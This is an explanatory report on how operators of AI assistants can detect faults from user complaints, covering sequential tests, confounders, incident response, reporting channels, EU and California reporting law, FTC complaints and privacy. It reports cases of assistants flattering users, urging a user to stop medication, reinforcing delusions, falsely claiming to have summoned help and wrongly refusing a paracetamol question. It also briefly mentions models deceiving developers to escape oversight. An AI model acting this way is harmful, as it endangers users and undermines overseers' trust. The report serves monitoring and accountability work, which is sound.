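Dai and colleagues developed the test to find people who suffer more than others, and their main examples group people by age, sex and race. Treating versions of an assistant as groups is an adaptation, though they suggest the similar idea of grouping patients by the batch of medicine they received to find badly made batches.

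One person may use several versions of the assistant in a day, so the operator should compare shares of conversations instead of shares of users. A version's share also changes during a rollout, for example from 5% to 50% in a week, so the operator should compare each day's complaints with that day's share.

The test is most useful early in a rollout. A version that handles half of all conversations can be over-represented among complaints by at most a factor of two, because it can't account for more than 100% of them. Once everyone has the new version, there is no other version to compare it with.

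Grouping complaints only by model version would be too narrow. Anthropic traced its six faults to its servers, software and settings, and the model often stayed the same while the faults came and went. The instruction to write less was released on the same day as a new model, Claude Opus 4.7, so users might easily have blamed that model, but the instruction also affected two older models. Testing the app version as a separate group could have pointed toward the instruction.

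### Why daily checking causes false alarms

An operator that runs an ordinary statistical test every day will eventually raise an alarm about a version that has nothing wrong with it. A single test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the operator tests each day's complaints separately for 30 days, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%.

Testing all the complaints received so far causes fewer false alarms than testing each day's complaints separately, because consecutive tests use overlapping data. Even so, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 25% with 20 evenly spaced checks. It keeps growing with more checks, since random variation will eventually produce a significant result at any fixed significance level.

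A sequential test avoids this by using a threshold that accounts for repeated checking. The operator can check after every complaint, and the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below the chosen level. Dai and colleagues tried two kinds. One raises the alarm when the group's report count exceeds the expected count by a margin that grows with the total number of reports. The other works like a series of bets.

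The betting version is easier to follow with numbers. Suppose a new version has 10% of conversations, and the operator wants to know whether it accounts for more than 25% of the complaints about sycophancy (β = 2.5). The operator starts with an imaginary £1 and bets that the next complaint will be about the new version. With a fixed stake of 0.5, the rules are:

- If the complaint is about the new version, multiply the money by 1 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.25) = 1.375.
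- If it is about another version, multiply the money by 1 − 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.875.

If exactly 25% of complaints are about the new version, the average multiplier is 0.25 × 1.375 + 0.75 × 0.875 = 1, so the operator can't expect to make money. Ville's inequality then limits the chance of the money ever reaching £20 to one in 20, so the operator can raise the alarm at £20 and keep its false-alarm rate at or below 5%, however often it checks.

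If 40% of complaints are about the new version, the money will typically pass £20 after about 63 complaints. In Dai and colleagues' method, a program adjusts the stake after each report, so the money grows faster when the evidence is strong.

Testing many groups requires a higher threshold, but the number of complaints needed grows much more slowly than the number of groups. For 200 combinations of version, platform and setting, the threshold would be 200 × £20 = £4,000. With the same shares as before, the money would reach this threshold after about 175 complaints, less than three times as many as for one group.

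Small differences take much longer to detect than large ones. For the counting test, halving the gap between the group's share of reports and the level being tested roughly quadruples the number of reports needed. Over-representation also takes longer to detect in a small group than in an equally over-represented large one. A fault like the routing error, which began with under 1% of requests, might therefore take many complaints to detect even if it was serious for the people affected.

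### Results for vaccines and mortgages

Dai and colleagues first applied the tests to reports in a US government database of myocarditis (inflammation of the heart muscle) after COVID-19 vaccination. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex, used β = 2 and set the false-alarm limit at 10%.

In a replay of the reports in the order they arrived, the betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on March 23, 2021, and males aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on May 8. Both groups are now known to have a raised risk. The approximate version of the counting test flagged the older group sooner, after 34 reports, and the strict version flagged it later, after 69.

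The date in March doesn't prove that regulators would have found the problem then, because Dai and colleagues already knew to test for myocarditis. They note, though, that case studies from early 2021 might have suggested it. Similarly, an operator can't test for a rise in a kind of complaint that its codebook doesn't include.

The second application was harder. It used 2019 data on about 183,000 people denied mortgages by three large US lenders. Dai and colleagues counted a denial as a harm if the applicant had a healthy level of debt compared with income. There were 115 groups, defined by race, sex and age. The data included no complaints, so they simulated three patterns of reporting. The table shows the betting test's average results over 100 random orders.

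| Who reports | Reports before the first alarm, β = 1.2 | True relative risk | Reports before the first alarm, β = 1.8 | True relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly people with healthy finances | 638 | 1.70 | 16,425 | 1.98 |
| Everyone denied a loan | 519 | 1.65 | 9,977 | 1.89 |
| Mostly people with poor finances | 403 | 1.65 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

The test usually found groups that were at higher risk, even when most reports came from people who hadn't suffered the harm. But when reports were a poor guide to harm, the test raised an alarm sooner and flagged a less severely affected group. So a quick alarm doesn't necessarily mean the fault is serious.

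Raising β from 1.2 to 1.8 made the test up to 26 times slower, and in one of the 100 runs for the first pattern, the test gave no alarm within 40,000 reports. Dai and colleagues recommend starting with a low β and raising it if the test stops quickly. Using the same data for both values is statistically valid.

When β was 1.6 and reports came mostly from people with poor finances, the first group that the approximate counting test flagged had an average relative risk of only 1.05. Some groups in that simulation had a report-to-incidence ratio up to 2.7 times the average. With b = 2.7, a flag guarantees a relative risk of only 1.6 ÷ 2.7, or about 0.6, so it is not evidence of extra harm. A sequential test limits false alarms caused by chance, but it can still flag a group wrongly if the assumption about who complains is wrong.

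### Other reasons for a rise

Complaints can rise because people have become more likely to complain. The European Medicines Agency lists several such causes for rises in drug complaints, including publicity about unfounded concerns, schemes that encourage reporting, duplicate reports and rapid growth in use. Each has a counterpart for AI assistants, and an operator can check for most of them.

#### Press coverage

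After a news story about sycophancy, users may notice flattery they would have ignored before, or report an old conversation. Cutroneo and colleagues call this notoriety bias and describe how it can spread to similar products. When a company withdrew the cholesterol drug cerivastatin, reports of the same kind of muscle damage increased for other drugs in its class.

If complaints about flattery double for the old version as well as the new one, the story is a more likely explanation than a fault in the new version. The operator should also plot complaints by the date of the conversation, since a rise that began before the story can't be due to it.

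A story can also lead people to report a real fault that they had been ignoring. To check whether the fault itself became more common, the operator can have a judge model review random conversations from before and after the rise, with the dates hidden. If sycophancy is equally common in both samples, the story probably changed only how often people reported it.

A new version attracts attention even without press coverage, so the operator can compare complaints in its first week with those in the first week of earlier versions, instead of with the quiet week before the launch.

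#### Campaigns and duplicates

The sequential test assumes that reports are independent of each other, which is no longer true if someone on a forum asks people to post the same complaint. In the betting example, ten copied complaints in a row about the new version would multiply the money by 1.375¹⁰, or about 24, enough to raise the alarm on their own.

Duplicate reports cause the same problem on a smaller scale. *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* notes that patients, doctors and manufacturers may all report the same case of a side effect. Similarly, one annoyed user of an assistant could click thumbs-down, write to support and post a review about the same incident.

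The operator should count at most one complaint per account for each fault, then run the test with and without complaints from the suspected campaign, as with coordinated reviews. If the test raises an alarm only when those complaints are included, someone should check them for original details, such as what the user had asked. Complaints in a campaign about a real fault will often include such details.

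#### A new feedback button

A change in how users submit complaints can look like a change in the assistant. Suppose a new version handles 10% of conversations and has a more prominent complaint button, which triples the rate at which its users complain. If harm is equally common in every version, the new one will produce 30 complaints for every 90 from the others, or 25% of the total. It will be over-represented by a factor of 2.5, the same as in the worked example, even though it causes no extra harm.

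The best check is to randomly assign users of each version to the old or new complaint button. If the new button triples complaints about the old version too, the operator knows how much of the rise to attribute to the button. Releasing the button and the version on different dates would also help, though something else might change between those dates.

A button can also change which harms people report. A form that offers "too flattering" as a reason will probably draw more complaints about flattery than an empty text box would. The operator should therefore treat a change to the list of reasons as it would treat a new button.

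#### A changed user mix

The people who use a new version may differ from those who use the old one. Suppose paying users complain about flattery in four of every 10,000 conversations and free users in one of every 10,000, whichever version they use. If paying users account for 80% of conversations with the new version and 20% with the old one, the overall complaint rates will be 3.4 and 1.6 per 10,000. The new version will appear about twice as bad, although neither group complains about it more often than about the old one.

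Analysing paying and free users separately would remove this difference. The operator can do the same for language, country and main use. The European Medicines Agency reports that analysing subgroups separately improved sensitivity and precision in large international databases, but warns that it may not help in small databases because each subgroup has too few reports.

Comparing users within subgroups can't account for differences that the operator hasn't recorded. For example, enthusiasts may switch to a new version first, and skilled users tend to object more often when something goes wrong. The most reliable solution is to choose at random who gets the new version during the rollout. The two groups should then be similar, even in unrecorded ways, and the operator can compare their complaint rates.

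## Acting on a signal and filing a formal report

Once an operator has ruled out the harmless explanations for a rise in complaints, it can work through six steps:

1. Preserve the evidence.
2. Reproduce the behaviour.
3. Estimate how severe and widespread it is.
4. Choose a remedy.
5. Add the case to the pre-release tests.
6. Tell the people who complained.

If someone may be in danger, the operator should limit the harm first and investigate afterwards. It should also decide early whether a law requires a formal report, because the legal deadlines start when the operator learns of the incident, even if it is still investigating.

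### From evidence to remedy

Suppose 12 people complain within three days of an update that an assistant encouraged them to stop taking prescribed medication. With the users' permission, the operator should save those conversations before their normal deletion date. It should also record the model version, system prompt, settings and any memories the assistant had stored about each user. It should keep a working copy of the whole system too, because a quick fix could otherwise destroy the evidence of what caused the fault.

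To reproduce the behaviour, the operator can replay each conversation up to the harmful reply and regenerate that reply many times. If the harmful advice appears in 5% of answers, the chance of missing it is 36% with 20 attempts and 5% with 60. Repeating the test on the previous version shows whether the update introduced the fault. Failing to reproduce the behaviour isn't a good reason to close the case, because some of Anthropic's faults occurred only on certain servers and a test run elsewhere would have looked normal.

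Next, the operator estimates how many people the fault has affected. Suppose users have had 200,000 conversations about medication since the update, and reviewers confirm the fault in six of a random sample of 20,000. The estimate is 60 harmful conversations, with a 95% interval of about 20 to 130. The severity rating should reflect what could plausibly happen to the worst-affected users. Someone who stops taking insulin could die within days, even if most other users only skipped a vitamin.

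| Remedy | What it can do | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Change the system prompt | Reduce the fault within hours | May work only partly, or cause new faults |
| Roll back the update | Remove whatever the update introduced | Also removes its improvements |
| Warn users | Reduce harm while the cause is still unknown | Many people ignore warnings |
| Help affected users | Reach people who have already acted on the advice | The operator has to identify and contact them |

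These remedies work best together, as when OpenAI changed the system prompt before rolling back the GPT-4o update. But neither step would help a user who had already stopped taking their tablets. That user needs a message that corrects the advice and tells them to contact a doctor or pharmacist. The notification for that message shouldn't mention the medication, since someone else might see it.

Withdrawing a model can also hurt people. FedScoop's *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools* quotes a user who described shaking and being unable to eat after OpenAI abruptly removed GPT-4o. The user also said their psychiatrist had to adjust their medication. FedScoop couldn't verify the account. An operator could reduce this risk by giving notice before withdrawing a model, unless the model is too dangerous to leave running.

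The new pre-release test should include many variations on the original conversations, because a model can learn to handle one wording and still fail on another. It should also include requests the assistant should help with, such as one from a user whose doctor has told them to reduce a dose and who wants help planning it. Otherwise, the operator might fix the unsafe advice by making the assistant refuse all questions about medication.

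Finally, the operator should tell the people who complained what it found and what it changed, even if it found no fault. Replika users who repeatedly downvoted sexual messages had no way of knowing whether anyone had noticed.

### Designing a reporting channel

An operator can get better complaints by designing the channel that collects them. Dai and colleagues propose "aggregated individual reporting", in which people report their experiences with a particular AI system, an administrator combines the reports over time, and certain results trigger action. The AI Incident Database, by contrast, mostly collects news events involving any AI system. As of June 2026, Dai and colleagues knew of no public channel of the kind they propose in mainstream use for AI.

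The first design choice is who runs the reporting channel. It could be the developer, an organisation that uses the product, or an outside body such as a government agency or charity. For example, a hospital could collect doctors' reports about an AI tool that writes up their appointments. If the tool kept making mistakes about medicines that patients take on a schedule, the hospital could warn its staff and ask the developer to fix it.

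The administrator also decides who may report. Some harms are most visible to the people around the user. Gizmodo's *‘This Was Trauma by Simulation’* describes a Utah woman's complaint to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer protection agency, that ChatGPT was telling her son not to take his medication during a delusional breakdown. She hadn't been able to find a phone number for OpenAI. A thumbs-down button would not have helped her, because the conversations were her son's.

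A report can describe one reply or a pattern over several weeks, such as an assistant repeatedly calling someone's partner a "chosen one". It can include the conversation, facts about the person, and their view of how serious the problem is. More detail makes a fault easier to reproduce, but a long form discourages people from reporting. A reasonable minimum would be what happened, when, and who was harmed, with the conversation optional.

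Administrators can combine reports using a sequential test, which suits a harm defined in advance, or clustering, which can reveal harms that nobody expected. Dai and colleagues compare two US government systems to show why combining reports matters. In one, officials monitor a vaccine database for side effects that appear unusually often. In the other, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint about a bank to that bank, which has to respond. This may help the customer, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or law that resulted from patterns across the complaints. Academics have found such patterns in the same data, so the limitation is in how the bureau uses the complaints.

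Finally, an operator should write down what will trigger action before the complaints arrive, when it has less reason to argue that a bad result doesn't count. One credible report that an assistant encouraged suicide could require a human review within a day, while complaints about flattery could wait for a statistical test.

#### The developer or an outside body

| | Run by the developer | Run by an outside body |
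|---|---|---|
| Information | Has logs, usage figures and update dates | Often has only the reports |
| Power to act | Can change or withdraw the model | Can publish findings, apply pressure or support a legal case |
| Main conflict or weakness | May ignore or hide embarrassing results | May run out of money |
| Harm to people who aren't users | Easy to leave out | Can be part of its purpose |

Outside channels have had mixed results. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, asked volunteers to report YouTube recommendations they regretted watching, and found that people who didn't speak English were the worst affected. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether the study led to any changes. FairFare, which collects pay data from ride-hailing drivers, contributed to new legislation. But UberCheats, a browser extension that also examined pay, no longer exists.

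A reporting channel run by the developer is better for stopping a fault quickly, while one run by an outside body is better for exposing a fault the developer would rather not discuss. The two could work together, with the outside body receiving copies of all reports and the developer telling it how many conversations users had with each version. The outside body could then compare the number of complaints about each version with how much it was used.

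Some regulators want developers to disclose more. In December 2025, 42 attorneys general, most of them from US states, wrote to 13 AI companies about "sycophantic and delusional" outputs, according to Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025). In the letter, which the Iowa Attorney General (2025) published, they asked the companies to do the following:

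- Offer complaint channels with an anonymous option, and test that they work.
- Categorise complaints about sycophancy and publish summary statistics.
- Log incidents publicly, with a stated response time (they suggest 24 hours for high-risk outputs).
- Notify users who may have received harmful outputs.
- Recall products if they can't stop dangerous outputs.

These were requests, though the attorneys general warned that inadequate safeguards might break existing laws.

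### Legal reporting thresholds in December 2026

Formal reporting laws cover far fewer cases than a complaint channel does. The table shows three sets of rules.

| | EU AI Act, Article 73 | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Signatories with general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" | Developers of frontier models |
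| Death | 10 days | 10 days | 15 days, if it is part of a "critical safety incident" |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days | 15 days | 15 days, under the same condition |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days | 15 days, under the same condition |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate deadline | 5 days | 15 days, under the same condition |
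| Imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | No separate deadline | No separate deadline | 24 hours, under the same condition |

Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. A general-purpose assistant usually falls outside it unless someone uses the assistant for one of these purposes. An incident is reportable if the system directly or indirectly causes a listed harm. Hunton, a law firm, notes that under the European Commission's draft guidance, a malfunction could be a large drop in accuracy or unexpected behaviour. Such a malfunction is reportable only if one of the harms follows. DLA Piper (2025), another law firm, reports that industry has widely criticised many of the terms as vague or undefined.

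Article 73 has a start date of August 2, 2026, but its practical effect in December is uncertain. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. Since Article 73 applies only to those systems, it may cover few cases before those dates. A provider of such a system should get legal advice rather than rely on the August date or assume the delay covers everything.

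The code of practice is more relevant to companies like OpenAI and Anthropic. It is voluntary, but it describes how developers of the most powerful models can meet the Act's separate duty to report serious incidents, which began to apply in August 2025. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the incidents developers must report within 15 days include serious harm to mental health. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused a death is enough to start the 10-day deadline. The developer then sends updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

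SB 53 has applied since January 1, 2026. It gives developers 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services, according to the text on CounselStack. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It includes harm from a catastrophic risk, which the California Assembly describes in its analysis of the bill as one that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The final law also counts serious injuries toward the 50. The other incidents it covers are deaths or injuries after someone steals or tampers with a model or its developer loses control of it, and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape oversight.

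#### Two complaints below the thresholds

The user who put £30,000 into a friend's café after the assistant praised the plan suffered a serious personal loss, but it was nowhere near $1 billion, and nobody lost control of the model. Under the EU code, the operator would have to argue about whether a bad investment is "serious harm to property". It probably isn't, though the wording leaves some doubt.

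In the second example, the assistant wrongly refused to answer the question about paracetamol. No listed harm followed, so none of the three requires a report. An over-refusal could in principle be reportable in the EU if it indirectly caused a death, but the operator might never learn what the user did next.

In the medication case, if an affected user needed hospital treatment after stopping their tablets, the EU code would probably require a report within 15 days. SB 53 probably wouldn't require one, even if the user died, because a single death from bad advice doesn't meet its definition. A company could therefore comply with SB 53 without ever reporting the kinds of harm people most often associate with sycophancy.

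An operator should keep its own record of cases that fall below the reporting thresholds, including why it didn't report them. Ten cases that seem minor separately may turn out to have the same cause, and a later injury could change the decision not to report.

Outsiders will also learn little from SB 53 reports. According to CalMatters (2025), people can't obtain companies' reports through public records requests, and companies can have trade secrets removed even from the versions that legislators receive. Members of the public can submit their own reports. The Office of Emergency Services must produce its first annual summary by January 1, 2027, according to State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* says it is unclear what consequences the reports will have.

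### Complaints to the Federal Trade Commission

People can complain to a consumer regulator without meeting any of these thresholds. Gizmodo used a public records request to obtain 93 complaints about ChatGPT that the FTC had received over about a year. Some were about fake ChatGPT websites or cancelling subscriptions. Others said that following bad instructions had made a puppy sick or burned someone's skin while they were cleaning a washing machine.

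The most serious complaints were about mental health. A user in Virginia said that ChatGPT had convinced them over several weeks that assassins were hunting them. A user in Washington State counted 71 exchanges in 57 minutes, during which ChatGPT assured them that they weren't hallucinating and later retracted this. A user in Pennsylvania with dangerously high blood pressure waited for human help that ChatGPT had falsely claimed to have contacted. *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes* reports seven FTC complaints alleging that chatbots caused or worsened delusions or paranoia.

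FedScoop obtained about 200 complaints about companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Many were about usage limits and poor customer service, and some people had confused xAI with unrelated cryptocurrency services. The two collections may overlap, so adding their counts could include some complaints twice.

Neither outlet could verify the complaints. Some complainants cited ChatGPT's statements as proof, such as a claim that its makers had programmed it to deceive people, but these are no stronger evidence than the confessions posted on X. The complaints are still useful because many describe what happened after the conversation, such as lost sleep or separation from family, which an operator would rarely find in its logs.

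The FTC stores complaints in a database that law-enforcement agencies share, and uses them to look for trends and decide what to investigate. It doesn't reply to each one. A spokesperson wouldn't tell FedScoop whether the agency was using complaints to investigate any AI service.

Several official actions came later:

- On September 11, 2025, the FTC announced an inquiry into how companion chatbots affect children and teenagers. Law Street Media's *A New Wave of Litigation Over AI Chatbots* lists Alphabet, Character Technologies, Meta, Instagram, OpenAI, Snap and xAI as its targets.
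- In December 2025, the attorneys general sent their letter.
- On June 1, 2026, Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, as the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) records.
- On September 30, 2026, the FTC confirmed a wider investigation of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over risks to consumers, which it had opened that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026).

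We can't tell how much the complaints contributed to any of these. The letter offers the best evidence of a link. Its signatories wrote that many of their offices had received similar complaints about chatbots and children, but they also cited lawsuits, news reports and research. The 2026 investigation followed disclosures that AI agents had attacked other organisations' computers, and Keith (2026) notes in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* that the FTC hasn't said whether it found any violations. Someone who needs a dangerous fault fixed this week therefore has good reason to contact the operator as well as the regulator.

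### Privacy and consent

Some people complain to the FTC about privacy. In FedScoop's *Responsive Complaints* (2025), one user objects that private ChatGPT conversations had become accessible through public links, and another accuses OpenAI of keeping data it claimed to have deleted. These users might strongly object to an operator reading their conversations, even to look for harm.

But an operator that reads nothing will miss most of the harms that users don't notice or don't mind. Operators can limit what they read in three main ways, each of which makes some harms harder to find.

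| Option | What the operator uses | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Opt-in data | Conversations from users who agreed to this use | Harms to everyone else, who may differ from those who agreed |
| Reported conversations only | Conversations that users chose to submit | Invisible failures, most sycophancy, and any measure of how common a harm is |
| Aggregate outputs | Summaries and counts, with no conversations | Rare harms, and the evidence needed to check a diagnosis |

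Opt-in data can give a misleading estimate of how common a harm is, even with a large sample. Suppose 10% of users are vulnerable and experience a harm in 1% of their conversations, compared with 0.1% for everyone else. If all users have the same number of conversations, the true rate is 0.19%. If 20% of vulnerable users opt in but 40% of the others do, the rate in the opt-in data is about 0.15%, which is more than a fifth too low. The operator could correct for this if it knew which users were vulnerable, but identifying them would raise further privacy problems.

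Using only reported conversations is the easiest option to justify, provided the form makes clear that it will send the whole conversation. Someone who clicks thumbs-down on the last reply may not realise they are also sharing what they wrote about their divorce 20 messages earlier. The form could show them what it will send and let them remove parts. Reviewers would sometimes lose context they need, but people may report more if they can protect the most personal details.

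Aggregate outputs, such as those from privacy-preserving clustering, keep conversations away from human readers. But a model still has to process the conversations, and some users may object to that too. An operator shouldn't tell users that nobody reads their chats if a model processes them.

For most operators, a combination of automated and human review is probably best. A model could check all conversations for a short, published list of severe harms, such as encouragement of suicide, and produce only counts for everything else. People would read only conversations that users had reported or agreed to share. They could read others when someone's life might be in danger, if the operator had told users about this exception in advance and recorded each use of it.

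A user's permission doesn't cover the other people mentioned in the conversation. A user who reports bad relationship advice may also share their partner's messages, diagnosis and full name. To reduce this problem, the operator can remove other people's identifying details before a reviewer opens the conversation, and restore them only if the reviewer needs to warn or help one of those people.
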